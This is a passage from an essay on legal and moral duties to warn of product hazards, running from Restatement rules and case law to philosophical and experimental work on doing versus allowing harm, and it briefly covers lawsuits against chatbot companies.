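The maker is in a different legal position because it sold the heater. The American Law Institute's Restatements summarise the law, and judges often follow them. Section 39 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts applies when someone's earlier conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm, even if that conduct was not a legal wrong. The person must take reasonable care to prevent or minimise the harm if it is of a type characteristic of the conduct.

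Nora Freeman Engstrom discusses this rule in a 2025 review for Jotwell, a website on legal scholarship. A version from 1934 already covered people who learn of the risk only later. In an example she adapts from that version, Mel lends his neighbour Fielding a car on Friday afternoon, reasonably believing it is in good repair. That evening Mel's wife mentions that the brakes were sluggish when she drove it earlier. Mel doesn't tell Fielding, who is hurt when the brakes fail on Saturday. Mel can be liable for not warning Fielding, even though he was blameless when he lent the car.

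Mel is in much the same position as the innocent poisoner. The rule supports the judgement that she owes her victim something, but it doesn't settle how much. It requires only reasonable care, and Engstrom points out that this sometimes means doing nothing, as when a driver whose car has stalled is wise to wait. The rule also doesn't explain why an innocent act should create a duty, which was the hard part of the moral argument.

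The word "characteristic" keeps the duty from applying to everyone who played some causal part. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, Bill takes his friend Mike to a basketball game, and Mike, distracted by his team's defeat, falls down the stairs. Mike would not have been there without Bill, but Bill has no duty to help him under section 39, because falling down the stairs isn't a characteristic risk of taking someone to a game. Similarly, leaking gas is a characteristic risk of selling gas heaters, but perhaps not of recommending one to a neighbor.

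Abraham and Kendrick think the test is empty. A court can limit liability for careless conduct to the risks that made it careless, but it can't do this for innocent conduct. They add that almost everything people do creates some risk, so without a working limit only pure bystanders would escape the duty.

The Restatement also seems to treat a maker's failure to warn as both misfeasance and nonfeasance. According to a comment on section 37, failing to warn about a hidden danger in one's own product isn't nonfeasance, because the seller's conduct as a whole, including the sale, created the risk. This resembles the view that the poisoner's morning and afternoon are parts of a single act. But section 39 covers cases where the risky conduct has stopped and the risk continues, and partly for that reason it is listed among the exceptions for nonfeasance. The heater firm fits both descriptions and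 has a duty either way. Abraham and Kendrick conclude from puzzles like this that courts should drop the distinction between misfeasance and nonfeasance and ask whether the defendant took reasonable care.

Few courts have had to work out what section 39 requires. *The Paradox of Continuing Risk*, the paper by Jonathan Cardi, Ashton Jenne and Chance Villarreal that Engstrom was reviewing, found that 32 American jurisdictions had adopted the rule but only Texas and West Virginia cite it often. Nobody mentioned the rule in many cases that it would have decided. Cardi, Jenne and Villarreal suspect that some lawyers have never heard of it.

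### Warnings at the sale and after it

More specific rules apply to companies that sell products. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on products liability, a product is defective if a reasonable warning would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. The missing warning is a defect in the product, just as a cracked valve would be. The seller has acted by selling a defective product, so a court doesn't need to decide whether the seller's silence was an act or an omission.

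The heater firm learned about the valve after the sale. Section 10 of the same Restatement requires a seller to send a warning later if a reasonable seller would do so, which depends on four conditions:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people who need a warning, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
- It can get a warning to them that they can act on.
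- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The firm meets all four conditions if it kept its customers' addresses. It then has to warn them, but it doesn't have to take the heaters back, because an American seller generally has to recall a product only if the government orders it to or it has already begun a recall. Some American states don't recognise a general duty to warn after the sale.

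Under Section 13, a company that buys the factory and customer list of a heater firm that has closed may have to warn the heaters' owners, although it never sold them anything, if it agrees to service the heaters or enters into a similar relationship from which it could profit. This rule is hard to reconcile with the view that duties to warn come only from having created the danger.

Canadian courts have been firmer about the continuing duty. In *Rivtow Marine v. Washington Iron Works* (1974), the makers of a crane had known for some time that it had dangerous structural faults, but hadn't told the logging company that was using it. After a similar crane collapsed and killed a man, the company had to stop work for repairs in its busiest season. The Supreme Court of Canada awarded it the profits it had lost because the warning came late, but not the cost of the repairs, which the crane would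 have needed anyway. So the court treated the harm caused by the failure to warn as separate from the harm caused by selling a faulty crane.

*Hollis v. Dow Corning* (1995) concerned a breast implant that ruptured inside a patient. The manufacturer had received reports of other ruptures that it couldn't explain, and the court held that it should have told doctors about them sooner, even without knowing the cause. A heater firm with one bad test on one used heater might also offer the excuse that it didn't know the cause. The manufacturer also argued that the patient's surgeon might not have passed a warning on, but the court refused to let it escape liability by pointing to what someone else might have failed to do. Most people similarly reject the claim that Franz merely allowed a death because Hans would have caused it.

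### The lighthouse that went dark

The law also has a rule for those who encourage others to rely on them, as the reassuring maker did. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the tug *Navajo* ran aground on Chandeleur Island, near the mouth of the Mississippi, while towing a barge of fertiliser. Seawater got into the cargo and did more than $62,000 of damage. The companies that sued said the island's lighthouse had gone out, and that the Coast Guard had missed a loose connection when it last checked the light three weeks earlier.

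The Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that the government could be liable. The Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse there, but once it did so and had "engendered reliance" on the light, it had to take care to keep it working. If the light failed, the Coast Guard had to take care to notice and to either repair it or warn sailors. The Court ruled on the allegations and sent the case back without deciding whether anybody had been negligent.

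An unlit lighthouse shows how silence can mislead. Sailors who know where the lights are but see none may conclude that their ship is somewhere else. The darkness can mislead them only because the light normally shines, just as a missing letter can mislead a customer who was promised one on a registration card.

A dark street lamp is less misleading, since anyone walking under it can see it is out. According to New York Appellate Digest's *Defendant’s Contract with the Town to Maintain Street Lights*, a state appeals court held that a maintenance contractor owed no duty to a pedestrian who said a lamp wasn't working when a car hit him. The court applied Cardozo's formula and found that the contractor had merely failed to be an instrument of good. The court based its reasoning on the contract, but the pedestrian's ability to see whether the lamp was lit seems a better reason to treat him differently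 from the sailors.

People can also rely on a service more than they should. Justice Stanley Reed's dissent in the lighthouse case was mostly about the statute that allows people to sue the government, but he noted that navigators had been told this was an "unwatched light". The heater firm might likewise print on its registration cards that it doesn't monitor old models. Customers who read this would have little reason to be reassured by its silence.

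American courts also recognise a duty not to stop others from helping. Abraham and Kendrick mention railways that carelessly ran over a fire hose, and a 1983 case in which a restaurant refused to let someone call the police. The restaurant had nothing to do with the danger and withheld only its own telephone, so by McMahan's criteria it probably just allowed the harm. Californian judges have since criticised the decision. The gas supplier that threatened the employee's brother did more than the restaurant, because it interfered with a warning that wasn't its own.

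### The leather spray

Failure to warn has sometimes led to criminal trials as well. From late 1980 a German manufacturer received reports that people had trouble breathing after using its leather sprays. Some developed fluid in the lungs and needed intensive care. In May 1981 the managing directors met and decided not to recall the sprays unless further tests found a genuine fault. More customers then fell ill, though nobody ever established which ingredient was responsible.

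In 1990 Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the directors' convictions for causing bodily harm. German criminal law punishes an omission like an act only if the person had a legal duty to prevent the result. The court held that the directors had this duty because the firm had put dangerous sprays on the market. It didn't require proof that they had been careless when the firm first sold the sprays. It was enough that the sprays created a danger the law disapproves of. The ruling goes well beyond Unruh's view that special obligations come from wronging people. Some German scholars objected that it left very little of the usual requirement that the earlier conduct be wrongful.

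The court also rejected the defence that a director's vote made no difference because the others would have outvoted him. It reasoned that every director could use this defence, and then nobody would be responsible for a decision they had all made. It treated the directors as jointly responsible for the failure to recall, even if none of them could have brought about a recall alone.

### Silence about shares

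Liability for silence is narrower in securities law, where it depends on what the silent party has already said. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), investors complained that a company had not told them about a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, which threatened the company's fuel oil storage business. A federal regulation required companies to disclose known trends of this kind, but the investors sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which forbids false statements and the omission of facts needed to keep other statements from misleading people.

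The Supreme Court held unanimously that the investors could not use this rule against a pure omission, though they could have used it against a half-truth. It illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Not mentioning it to his parents is a pure omission, while telling them that he had dessert is a half-truth.

The Court defines a pure omission more narrowly than the cake example suggests. Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"* reports that the definition covers silence in circumstances that "do not give any particular meaning to that silence". An ordinary manufacturer's silence might fit this description, but the silence of a firm that had sent out the registration card would not. Even if the same rule applied to heaters, that firm could not assume that the decision would protect it.

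The Court did not approve of the company's silence either. Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split* explains that the federal securities regulator can still enforce the disclosure rules. The justices also left open whether other parts of Rule 10b-5 cover pure omissions, and what counts as a statement. The case decided only which omissions investors may sue over under one clause, and people who cite it as a general licence to keep quiet are reading too much into it.

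### Lawsuits over chatbots

Families have begun to bring failure-to-warn claims against AI companies. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose service lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* she argued that the app was badly designed and that the company had failed to warn of its dangers. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead in May 2025. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so the case produced no verdict on whether the company should have warned anyone.

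In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the maker of ChatGPT in August 2025 over his suicide, and their claims included failure to warn. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him more than a hundred times to seek help.

Many more suits have followed. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in a single day, and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints around the same time, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three negligence suits that month, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

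The distinction between misfeasance and nonfeasance should matter less in these cases than it does for the heater, because the companies were still running their chatbots when the users were harmed, as Thomson's trolley driver was still driving. The companies can more easily dispute whether a chatbot is a product, what they knew, and whether a warning would have prevented the harm. A plaintiff will find that last point hard to prove when the user is a distressed teenager who might ignore any notice on the screen, and may do better to argue that the company should have warned the parents.

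### Europe's new product rules

The EU has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) describes a package called the Digital Omnibus that has changed deadlines under the AI Act, which is a separate law.

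Someone who sues under the directive doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The word "entitled" means an industry can't lower the standard by routinely hiding its faults. This avoids the problem Blair raised for Woollard's theory, but it leaves judges to work out what people are entitled to.

Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. They lose this defence if the defect is due to the lack of a software update that was needed for safety and within their control. A company can therefore be liable for something it failed to do after the sale, even though the directive doesn't itself oblige anyone to provide updates.

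Another EU law directly requires manufacturers to give warnings. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a security flaw, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A full notification must follow within 72 hours. Unlike the heater firm's letter, these reports go to public authorities, but the law also requires manufacturers to inform affected users.

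The Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, and EU lawmakers have since split over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Green member remarked that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in their house.

### How far the law is a guide to morality

Judges seem to have found the same line as the doctrine of doing and allowing while settling real disputes. This is limited evidence for the doctrine, because the stranger's freedom to keep quiet has a partly accidental history. According to a comment in the second Restatement, which Abraham and Kendrick quote, early courts were too busy with flagrant misbehaviour to worry much about people who merely did nothing. The treatise with the swimmer on the dock calls some of the resulting decisions "shocking in the extreme".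 Lawyers who apply the rule don't generally think the swimmer behaved acceptably.

Some countries impose a general duty to help in emergencies. In Germany, for example, it is a crime not to help in an accident or a common danger when help is needed and can reasonably be expected. A prosecutor might try to use this law against an outsider who failed to warn of a technological hazard. But German judges may give a lighter sentence for causing harm by omission than for causing the same harm by an act, so German law still distinguishes between the two.

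Courts also have practical reasons not to hold strangers liable. If the family of Bennett's fire victim could sue everyone who might have telephoned her, there would be too many defendants for a court to handle. It is also hard to prove what a stranger knew, whereas a firm's files can show what it knew. These practical reasons don't make the outsider's silence any better if he did read the test result.

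The aim of deterring harm makes the rules differ even more from morality. If firms had to warn people only about faults they knew of, they would have a reason to stop testing, so many rules also cover faults they should have known of. American courts generally won't let a plaintiff use a later warning as proof that the firm should have given one earlier, because firms might then be afraid to send warnings. And under strict liability, a firm whose heater poisons a family may have to compensate them even if it never learned of the fault, so losing such a case doesn't show that the firm behaved badly.

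Practical considerations could explain why the law singles out the maker. A manufacturer usually knows the most about its product, can reach buyers cheaply and can spread the cost of warnings over its prices. So a legislator who saw no moral difference between the maker and an outsider might still put the duty to warn on the maker.

These explanations work less well for Mel, who lent his neighbour Fielding a car. Mel had no customers and charged nothing. His wife knew as much about the brakes as he did and could have warned Fielding as easily. Yet section 39 gives Mel a duty to warn because he lent the car, and gives his wife none if she had no part in the loan. This is modest evidence that people think creating a danger matters in its own right, though the lawyers who wrote the rule may simply have shared the philosophers' intuitions.

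## Whether failing to warn is a lesser wrong

In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels argued that the difference between doing harm and merely allowing it doesn't matter morally. Most people who try to classify a failure to warn as one or the other assume that the difference matters. If Rachels was right, the outsider who read the test result can't excuse himself by saying that he only let the family die.

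### The poisoned cup

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells two stories by Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought that Smith behaved no worse than Jones, although only Smith killed anyone. He concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and that if most killings are worse, something else about them must explain it.

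The comparison also works for a failure to warn. Suppose a man poisons his aunt's cocoa so that he can inherit her house. In a second story, another nephew with the same aim arrives with poison in his pocket, sees that somebody has already poisoned the cup, and says nothing while his aunt drinks. Few people would think much better of the second nephew than of the first.

Scott Hill objects that Rachels's stories don't match, because Jones could choose between killing his cousin and letting him die, whereas Smith had no chance to merely let his cousin die. Hill adds a third case, in which a man finds his cousin drowning and chooses to kill him instead of letting him drown. Hill thinks this man behaves worse than Smith or Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. But a nephew who emptied the poisoned cup and refilled it with his own poison might strike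 us as worse only because he seemed so keen to do the killing himself.

The philosopher Frances Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are on a par even in Rachels's own stories. She thinks we could kill Smith afterwards if that would bring the boy back to life, but not Jones. By the same reasoning, if only a nephew's liver could save the aunt, a surgeon could take it from the nephew who poisoned her but not from the one who watched. The difference is less obvious when the nephew would lose less. Most people would probably take his savings to buy an antidote in either story.

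Kagan argues that even if Smith and Jones behaved equally badly, nothing follows about killing and letting die in general. Kamm provides a pair in which killing seems worse. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could turn it onto a track where it would kill five others. If killing were no worse than letting die, she could toss a coin, but it seems clear that she must leave the trolley alone. One matched pair can't settle the question for every case, because Rachels's pair would then show that killing is never worse and Kamm's would show that it always is.

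Kagan thinks Rachels's inference assumes that moral factors add up, so that if killing makes conduct worse at all, it must do so every time. But the factors may combine differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that killing someone and letting someone die both score 100 for badness when there is no excuse. A good excuse, such as having to save one's own life, might take 90 off the score for letting die but only 10 off the score for killing. The nephews have no excuse, so both score 100, and comparing them could never show that an excuse counts for more in one case than in the other.

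Quinn's point about police break-ins supports a similar conclusion. He thinks blame for violating a right depends much more on a person's motive and the harm he expects than on how easily other reasons can override the right. The nephew who watches is as greedy as the one who poisons and expects the same death, so he can be equally to blame, even if keeping quiet would be easier to justify than poisoning someone.

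Samuel Scheffler argues that we can't give up a distinction of this kind. To hold ourselves to any moral requirement, he says, we must see ourselves as responsible for what we do in a way that we aren't for everything we could have prevented. This is a reason to draw a line somewhere, but it doesn't establish which side a manufacturer falls on when it says nothing about the dangers of its own product.

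### The tennis player's dinner

Rachels relied on his readers sharing his reaction. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) studied how people judge acts and omissions by giving 57 students at the University of Pennsylvania a story about a failure to warn.

John, the best player at his tennis club, has reached the final of a tournament against the professional Ivan Lendl. The winner will get $10,000 more than the loser. Before dinner with Ivan the night before the final, John remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing before Ivan chooses. In another, Ivan orders it himself and John says nothing, though he realises a warning would make Ivan change his order. In a third, Ivan orders a different dressing and John talks him out of it. In all three,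 Ivan gets a stomach ache and loses the match. In three further endings, Ivan wins anyway.

The students read the endings side by side, rated John's immorality from 0 to −100 and wrote down their reasons. Thirty-seven of them (65%) judged John's silence less bad than his recommendations, and only one judged it worse. In a second story, a witness protects the driver who caused an accident, either by lying to the police or by telling them nothing. Thirty-nine students (68%) thought the lie was worse, and none thought the silence was. Among students who rated the two differently, the average gap was about 28 points, although for some it was a single point.

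Most of these students justified their ratings by citing causation. Of the 26 who judged John's silence more leniently and gave clear answers about causation, 22 said he played a larger part in causing the stomach ache when he recommended the dressing. Some said it wasn't his responsibility to warn Ivan. One wrote that by keeping quiet John "doesn't plant the seed", which is close to Foot's distinction between starting a sequence of events and letting it continue. One student who saw no difference wrote that the witness's silence was "just as bad as lying".

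John is in much the same position as the outsider. He didn't put the pepper in the dressing, and he keeps quiet for his own gain, like an engineer protecting his shares in the gas supplier. The students might have been harsher on a silent cook, who had made the dressing and would be more like the heater's maker.

The stories also vary more than whether someone does harm or allows it. When John recommends the dressing, he abuses Ivan's trust as well as making him ill, and the witness who blames the wrong driver lies. Someone who thinks misleading people is worse than leaving them ignorant could give the same ratings without believing that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

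In a second experiment, John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it unprompted, so he keeps quiet. His plan is the same as if he had spoken, just as Jones had the same plan as Smith. Of the 33 students who agreed that his intention was the same, 10 thought that recommending the dressing was worse, under a third compared with nearly two-thirds in the first experiment. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the students gave their answers in a different way and didn't learn whether Ivan fell ill. Still, some students in the first experiment may have judged the recommendation more harshly because they assumed that a person who acts is more determined to do harm.

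People who read several endings together may also look for a difference because they think they are expected to find one. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, avoided this by showing each of 313 Americans only one ending of each story. When John won, those who read that he had recommended the dressing rated his immorality at 78 out of 100 on average, and those who read that he had said nothing rated it at 64. Across all the endings, the gap was 0.45 standard deviations in the story about the tennis player and 0.47 in the one about the witness. A score of 64 is still high, so these participants thought failing to warn Ivan was less bad than tricking him, but far from trivial.

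Participants in the replication also rated John's recommendation as more intentional than his silence, although he has the same thoughts in both cases. They also gave the recommendation higher scores on a question about causation, but that question was whether John understood how his behaviour would affect Ivan, which is closer to a question about what he knew.

Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 results from 21 samples and found an average gap between action and inaction of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The gap was larger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. They found some sign of publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often, but the gap remained after most corrections for it. The gap may also depend on whether the person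 has a responsible role, which would matter for a manufacturer, but there were too few studies to be confident.

### Whether the difference is a bias

Spranca and colleagues call this pattern "omission bias". On their account, people learn a useful rule that harmful omissions tend to be less bad than harmful acts, because omissions often result from ignorance or weaker intentions. People then apply the rule even where knowledge and intention are the same, like a pupil who learns to multiply base by height to find the area of a parallelogram and does the same with a trapezoid. The rule is also convenient because it lets people feel innocent while they ignore harm they could easily prevent.

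The ratings of John can't show that anyone was mistaken. Spranca and colleagues assumed, partly because of Bennett's arguments, that acts and omissions are morally equivalent, all else being equal. A defender of the doctrine, who rejects that assumption, would expect the same ratings and consider them correct.

An experiment about medical choices gives better evidence of bias. A patient has an infection with a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage, and a treatment would remove that danger but has a 15% chance of causing the same damage. Forty-eight participants rated the options as if they were the patient, the patient's doctor, or an official deciding for many patients. They preferred to do nothing in 13% of the comparisons. When the treatment was the riskier option, they preferred it in only 2%. A patient who accepts a higher risk of brain damage to avoid acting isn't respecting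 anybody's rights, so the doctrine can't defend the choice. But people made this choice much less often than they favoured John's silence, so the bias can't explain most of their judgement of him.

Other experiments examined which features of acts people find objectionable. In one story, a soldier fails to receive a radio message that would have sent him on a difficult mission. Fourteen of 27 participants thought it worse if he blocked the antenna by standing beside it than if he left it pointing the wrong way. He fails to do something in both versions, but the message would have arrived without him only in the version where he is in the way. This resembles the existence test that Kagan discusses. Bennett's distinction depends on how many ways there were to bring about the harm, but hardly any of the 20 participants in a follow-up cared about this.

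The example of the torturer Franz shows that the test these participants found appealing is poor. They may therefore be right that failing to warn differs morally from doing harm but wrong about why. Many philosophers share the participants' reactions to such cases, but this gives the doctrine little support, because philosophers built their theories partly on those reactions.

The experiments also measure how immoral people think John is, whereas the doctrine is about what could justify his conduct. A more direct test would give him a decent excuse, such as a gambler's threat to break his arm unless Ivan eats the dressing. We could ask one group whether John may keep quiet, and another whether he may recommend the dressing. If many more people excused the silence than the recommendation, the result would match the doctrine's prediction, though a sceptic could still call it a bias.

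In *The Doing/Allowing Distinction*, Colombo (2018) argues that neither matched pairs of cases like Rachels's nor evidence that wording affects people's judgements settles the matter. People keep disagreeing about the pairs, and attempts to isolate the distinction from the other details of a story fail.

### When blame decides what counts as doing

In the tennis story, nobody had to decide whether John's silence was a way of doing harm. Fiery Cushman, Joshua Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong found in 2008 that when people do have to classify behaviour, they are more likely to describe it as doing harm if they think it morally bad. Judgements about doctors fit this pattern. People tend to say that a patient's illness killed her if she wanted to die, but that her doctor ended her life if she didn't, whether the doctor withheld treatment or gave her a lethal injection.

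Barry and colleagues tested this with their stories about John, Tom and the cart. Half of the 240 participants read that John knew Tom was in danger and could easily have spared him, and half read that he couldn't have known. The odds that people would call the case "allowing harm" were about three and a half times as high when John was innocent. His innocence affected the answers even when he pushed the cart himself, which is a very clear case of doing harm. But when he merely failed to stop the cart, nearly everyone said he allowed the harm, whether or not he was to blame. With only 30 people reading each version, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

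In another experiment, participants could also choose "enabling harm". This was the most common answer when John put down a rock that stopped Tom from escaping (53% when John was culpable and 77% when he was innocent). It was also the most common when he removed a rock that would have stopped the cart (37% and 63%), though when John was culpable it received only one more response than "doing harm". Barry and colleagues conclude that people recognise enabling as a separate category. That category might fit the maker that silences its employee. However, 53% of those who read about an innocent John pushing the cart also called that enabling. Some of them may have wanted a milder word for harm that wasn't his fault.

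Given these findings, anyone who accuses a company of doing harm by keeping quiet risks arguing in a circle. Suppose a critic is outraged to learn that the heater firm hid a deadly fault to save the cost of a few thousand stamps. The outrage makes "the firm killed that family" sound like the right description. The critic then argues that because the firm killed them, its silence is as hard to justify as a killing. But the critic chose the word "killed" out of outrage and is now using it to justify that outrage.

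One way to check for this is to change only the motive. Suppose a clerk had lost the test result, so that the owners still received no letter. A critic who would then say that the firm merely let the family die may have been judging the firm's character in the original case. Quinn's theory does allow motive to affect the classification, but a critic who relies on that has to defend the theory, including its odd verdicts about gas commissions. People who sympathise with the firm should make the same check, since their sympathy may incline them to say that it only let something happen.

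Colombo thinks that moral expectations are already part of how we classify conduct, so the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters morally, but there is sometimes no single correct way to draw it. On this view, calling the maker's silence "doing harm" could fairly express the belief that the maker ought to have written to its customers, but it can't also be the reason for that belief. The critic needs some other reason, such as that the firm sold the family the heater or told them they could sleep beside it. The critic can then object to the silence without first proving that it was a kind of killing.

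## How strict the duty to warn is

A critic who concedes that the heater firm merely let the family die can still insist that it had a strict duty to warn them. If the firm's silence was only a failure to help, it follows at most that the duty to warn people about a leak is weaker than the duty not to gas them. The duty not to gas people is one of the strictest we have, so a weaker duty can also be strict.

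### Costs and competing reasons

In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry measures how strict a duty is partly by what could justify breaking it. One possible justification is the burden of fulfilling the duty, and another is a good that a person can achieve only by breaking it. The outsider appeals to the first if he would lose his job for speaking, and to the second if he would have to abandon two injured people to speak.

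A duty can be strict on one of these measures and less strict on the other. For example, the duty to feed one's starving children can require parents to sell their house but doesn't permit them to murder anyone. Similarly, the maker might have to spend a year's profits on tracing its customers, even though its driver may not run over a man on the road to reach them in time.

Barry also considers what people owe after breaking a duty. In his example of the poisoned river, he thinks someone who dumped her waste there to keep her job might have been justified, but would still owe the victim compensation. Likewise, if a fire at its factory gave the heater firm a good reason to delay its warning letters, the firm might still owe something to a family poisoned in the meantime. An outsider delayed by the same fire would probably owe the family only an explanation.

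### An easily overridden duty

Quinn uses police break-ins to show that violating an easily overridden right can be as bad as violating a stronger one if nothing overrides either. The same applies to a firm that fails to warn buyers of a hazard. Suppose, with invented figures, that a duty to warn people is overridden if the warning costs more than £5,000, and a duty not to poison them only if compliance costs more than £5 million. If writing to the buyers costs £3,000, the firm has no excuse under either duty. Whether its silence counts as doing harm or merely allowing it matters only if the letters cost something in between, such as £50,000. Anyone who defends a silent firm by saying that it merely allowed harm therefore also has to show that a warning would have been expensive.

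Quinn's reason for making negative rights harder to override doesn't excuse someone who fails to give a warning because they can't be bothered to write a letter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he imagines a morality in which killing is no harder to justify than letting die. A man trapped on a road could then object to being run over only if he would lose more than other people would gain. His wishes wouldn't decide the matter, so Quinn concludes that his body would not really belong to him. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that we could just as well give priority to rights over the upper half of the body, and that Quinn hasn't found anything that makes negative rights specially worth respecting.

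Even if Quinn is right, the family's claim to a warning letter doesn't threaten anyone's authority over his own body. Woollard's related concern, that other people's needs might take over our lives, counts against a duty to spend every weekend looking for faulty heaters, but hardly against a duty to report a fault one has already found.

### Demanding duties to help

*The Implications of Failing to Assist* (Barry and Øverland 2014) uses a principle called Moderate, which requires people to prevent something very bad from happening to someone else if they can do so with no more than a moderate sacrifice, relative to what is at stake for that person. To save a drowning child, a passer-by must accept muddy clothes and perhaps even a broken limb, but not the loss of a limb, a home or retirement savings. By this standard, if posting a letter is not enough, the outsider must face an angry manager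 and give up his holiday to find the family. It is less clear that he must lose his job, which might be anything from a nuisance to a disaster, depending on the engineer.

Promises and professional roles can require people to do more. A lifeguard can't stay in her chair because the water is cold, even though she didn't push anyone in. A gas fitter who has agreed to inspect a heater every autumn can't ignore a worn valve to avoid paperwork. If he did, he would merely be allowing the leak, but he would have very little excuse.

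Barry and Øverland also argue that a duty to help can become more demanding when someone neglects it. In their example, a bystander called Bill must bear a burden of up to 10 units to save a child from a river. He could throw her a float at a burden of 1 unit, but doesn't. The current then carries her into rough water, where a rescue would involve a burden of 15 units. A passer-by who has only just arrived may walk on, because that exceeds the 10-unit limit. Bill must still rescue her, because she is in rough water partly as a result of his earlier failure.

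One way to calculate his new limit is to add the 9 units by which he fell short to the original 10, which makes 19. Barry and Øverland find this too crude. This method adds nothing if the first rescue would have required a sacrifice of exactly 10 units, even though Bill would still have neglected his duty. It also seems to add too little if he could have saved the child by pressing a button while he drank his tea.

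By January the outsider may be in a position like Bill's. In October he could have copied the buyers' addresses from a file and written to them. Somebody has since destroyed the file, so he would have to take unpaid leave and knock on doors to warn them. He might reasonably refuse if he had read the test result that morning, but not after knowing about it for three months. So a duty to warn can become quite demanding even for someone who has done no harm.

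### A scale of costs

According to Woollard, Barry and Øverland hold in their later book that people must sacrifice much more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it. The same order applies to what people must sacrifice to protect someone who is already in danger. Barry and Øverland's reason is that the victims of people who do or enable harm would usually have been fine without them. People who do harm also have more control over whether it happens than those who enable it.

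*Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* uses two examples to compare doing harm with failing to warn. In the first, a motorist who hasn't checked his brakes is spinning towards you in his car. Barry thinks you may kill him if nothing else will stop the car from disfiguring you permanently. However, he doesn't think you may kill a bystander who negligently failed to warn you, even if you needed the warning to survive. In the second, someone who carelessly knocks a person into a pool must make very large sacrifices to get her out, while someone who hears what sounds like a struggle and doesn't investigate need not sacrifice as much.

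Susanne Burri and Lars Christie disagree, arguing that both kinds of failure make people liable to bear the same costs when blame and stakes are equal. Barry replies that this fits badly with the view that killing is worse than letting die, but he accepts that blame can reverse the usual order. It seems fair to impose greater costs on a very culpable bystander than on an innocent contributor. So an engineer who keeps quiet to protect his shares might be liable for more than a maker that never learned of the fault.

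Woollard's example of the two cars shows that whether someone does, enables or allows harm doesn't alone determine how strict their duty is. Bob must accept a greater burden to avoid driving away the victim's car than to avoid driving away his own. Woollard says this is because he does harm only with the victim's car. Barry says that Bob enables harm in both versions, but that taking the victim's car also violates his property rights and would be less burdensome to avoid. On either view, threatening an employee who is about to send her own warning is hard to justify.

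A firm may honestly doubt that its heater valve caused a death. Barry's *Précis of Responding to Global Poverty* argues that affluent people who are unsure whether they have contributed to poverty should err towards doing too much for the poor rather than wait for proof that would satisfy a court. If the same holds for the firm, it should warn its customers while its engineers still disagree about whether the valve was at fault.

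### What sellers owe their customers

Barry and Øverland's scale is about how people are related to a harm. Carson (2001), in *Deception and Withholding Information in Sales*, starts instead from the seller's relationship with customers. He lists four duties that bind salespeople unless a stronger reason overrides them:

- to warn customers of potential hazards
- not to lie to them or deceive them
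- to answer their questions about the product fully and honestly
- not to steer them towards purchases that the seller has reason to think will harm them

The duty to warn is separate from the duty not to deceive, so a customer who has never thought about the valve has as strong a complaint as one who wrongly believes it is safe.

Carson defends these duties with the golden rule. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying and Deception*, his version is that if I claim someone may treat another person in a certain way, I can't consistently object when somebody treats me, or someone I love, the same way in similar circumstances. A director who thinks the firm may hide the fault would have to accept another firm hiding a fault in the heater in his daughter's bedroom, and few directors would. But the outsider would also want a warning about his own daughter's heater, so the golden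 rule seems to support a duty for him too. It doesn't explain by itself why a seller should have to bear a greater burden than the outsider.

The philosopher David Holley derives the seller's duty from the social role of a salesperson. In *Information Disclosure in Sales* (1998), he argues that sellers must generally disclose what a buyer would need to make a reasonable judgement about whether to buy. Carson objected that this leaves it unclear in some cases whether the seller must disclose. Holley replied in *Alternative Approaches to Applied Ethics* (2002) that Carson had largely misunderstood him, and that they have different ideas of what moral rules can do. Carson looks for fundamental rules to apply to cases, whereas Holley thinks we can't apply a useful rule without knowing some typical examples and the role it belongs to.

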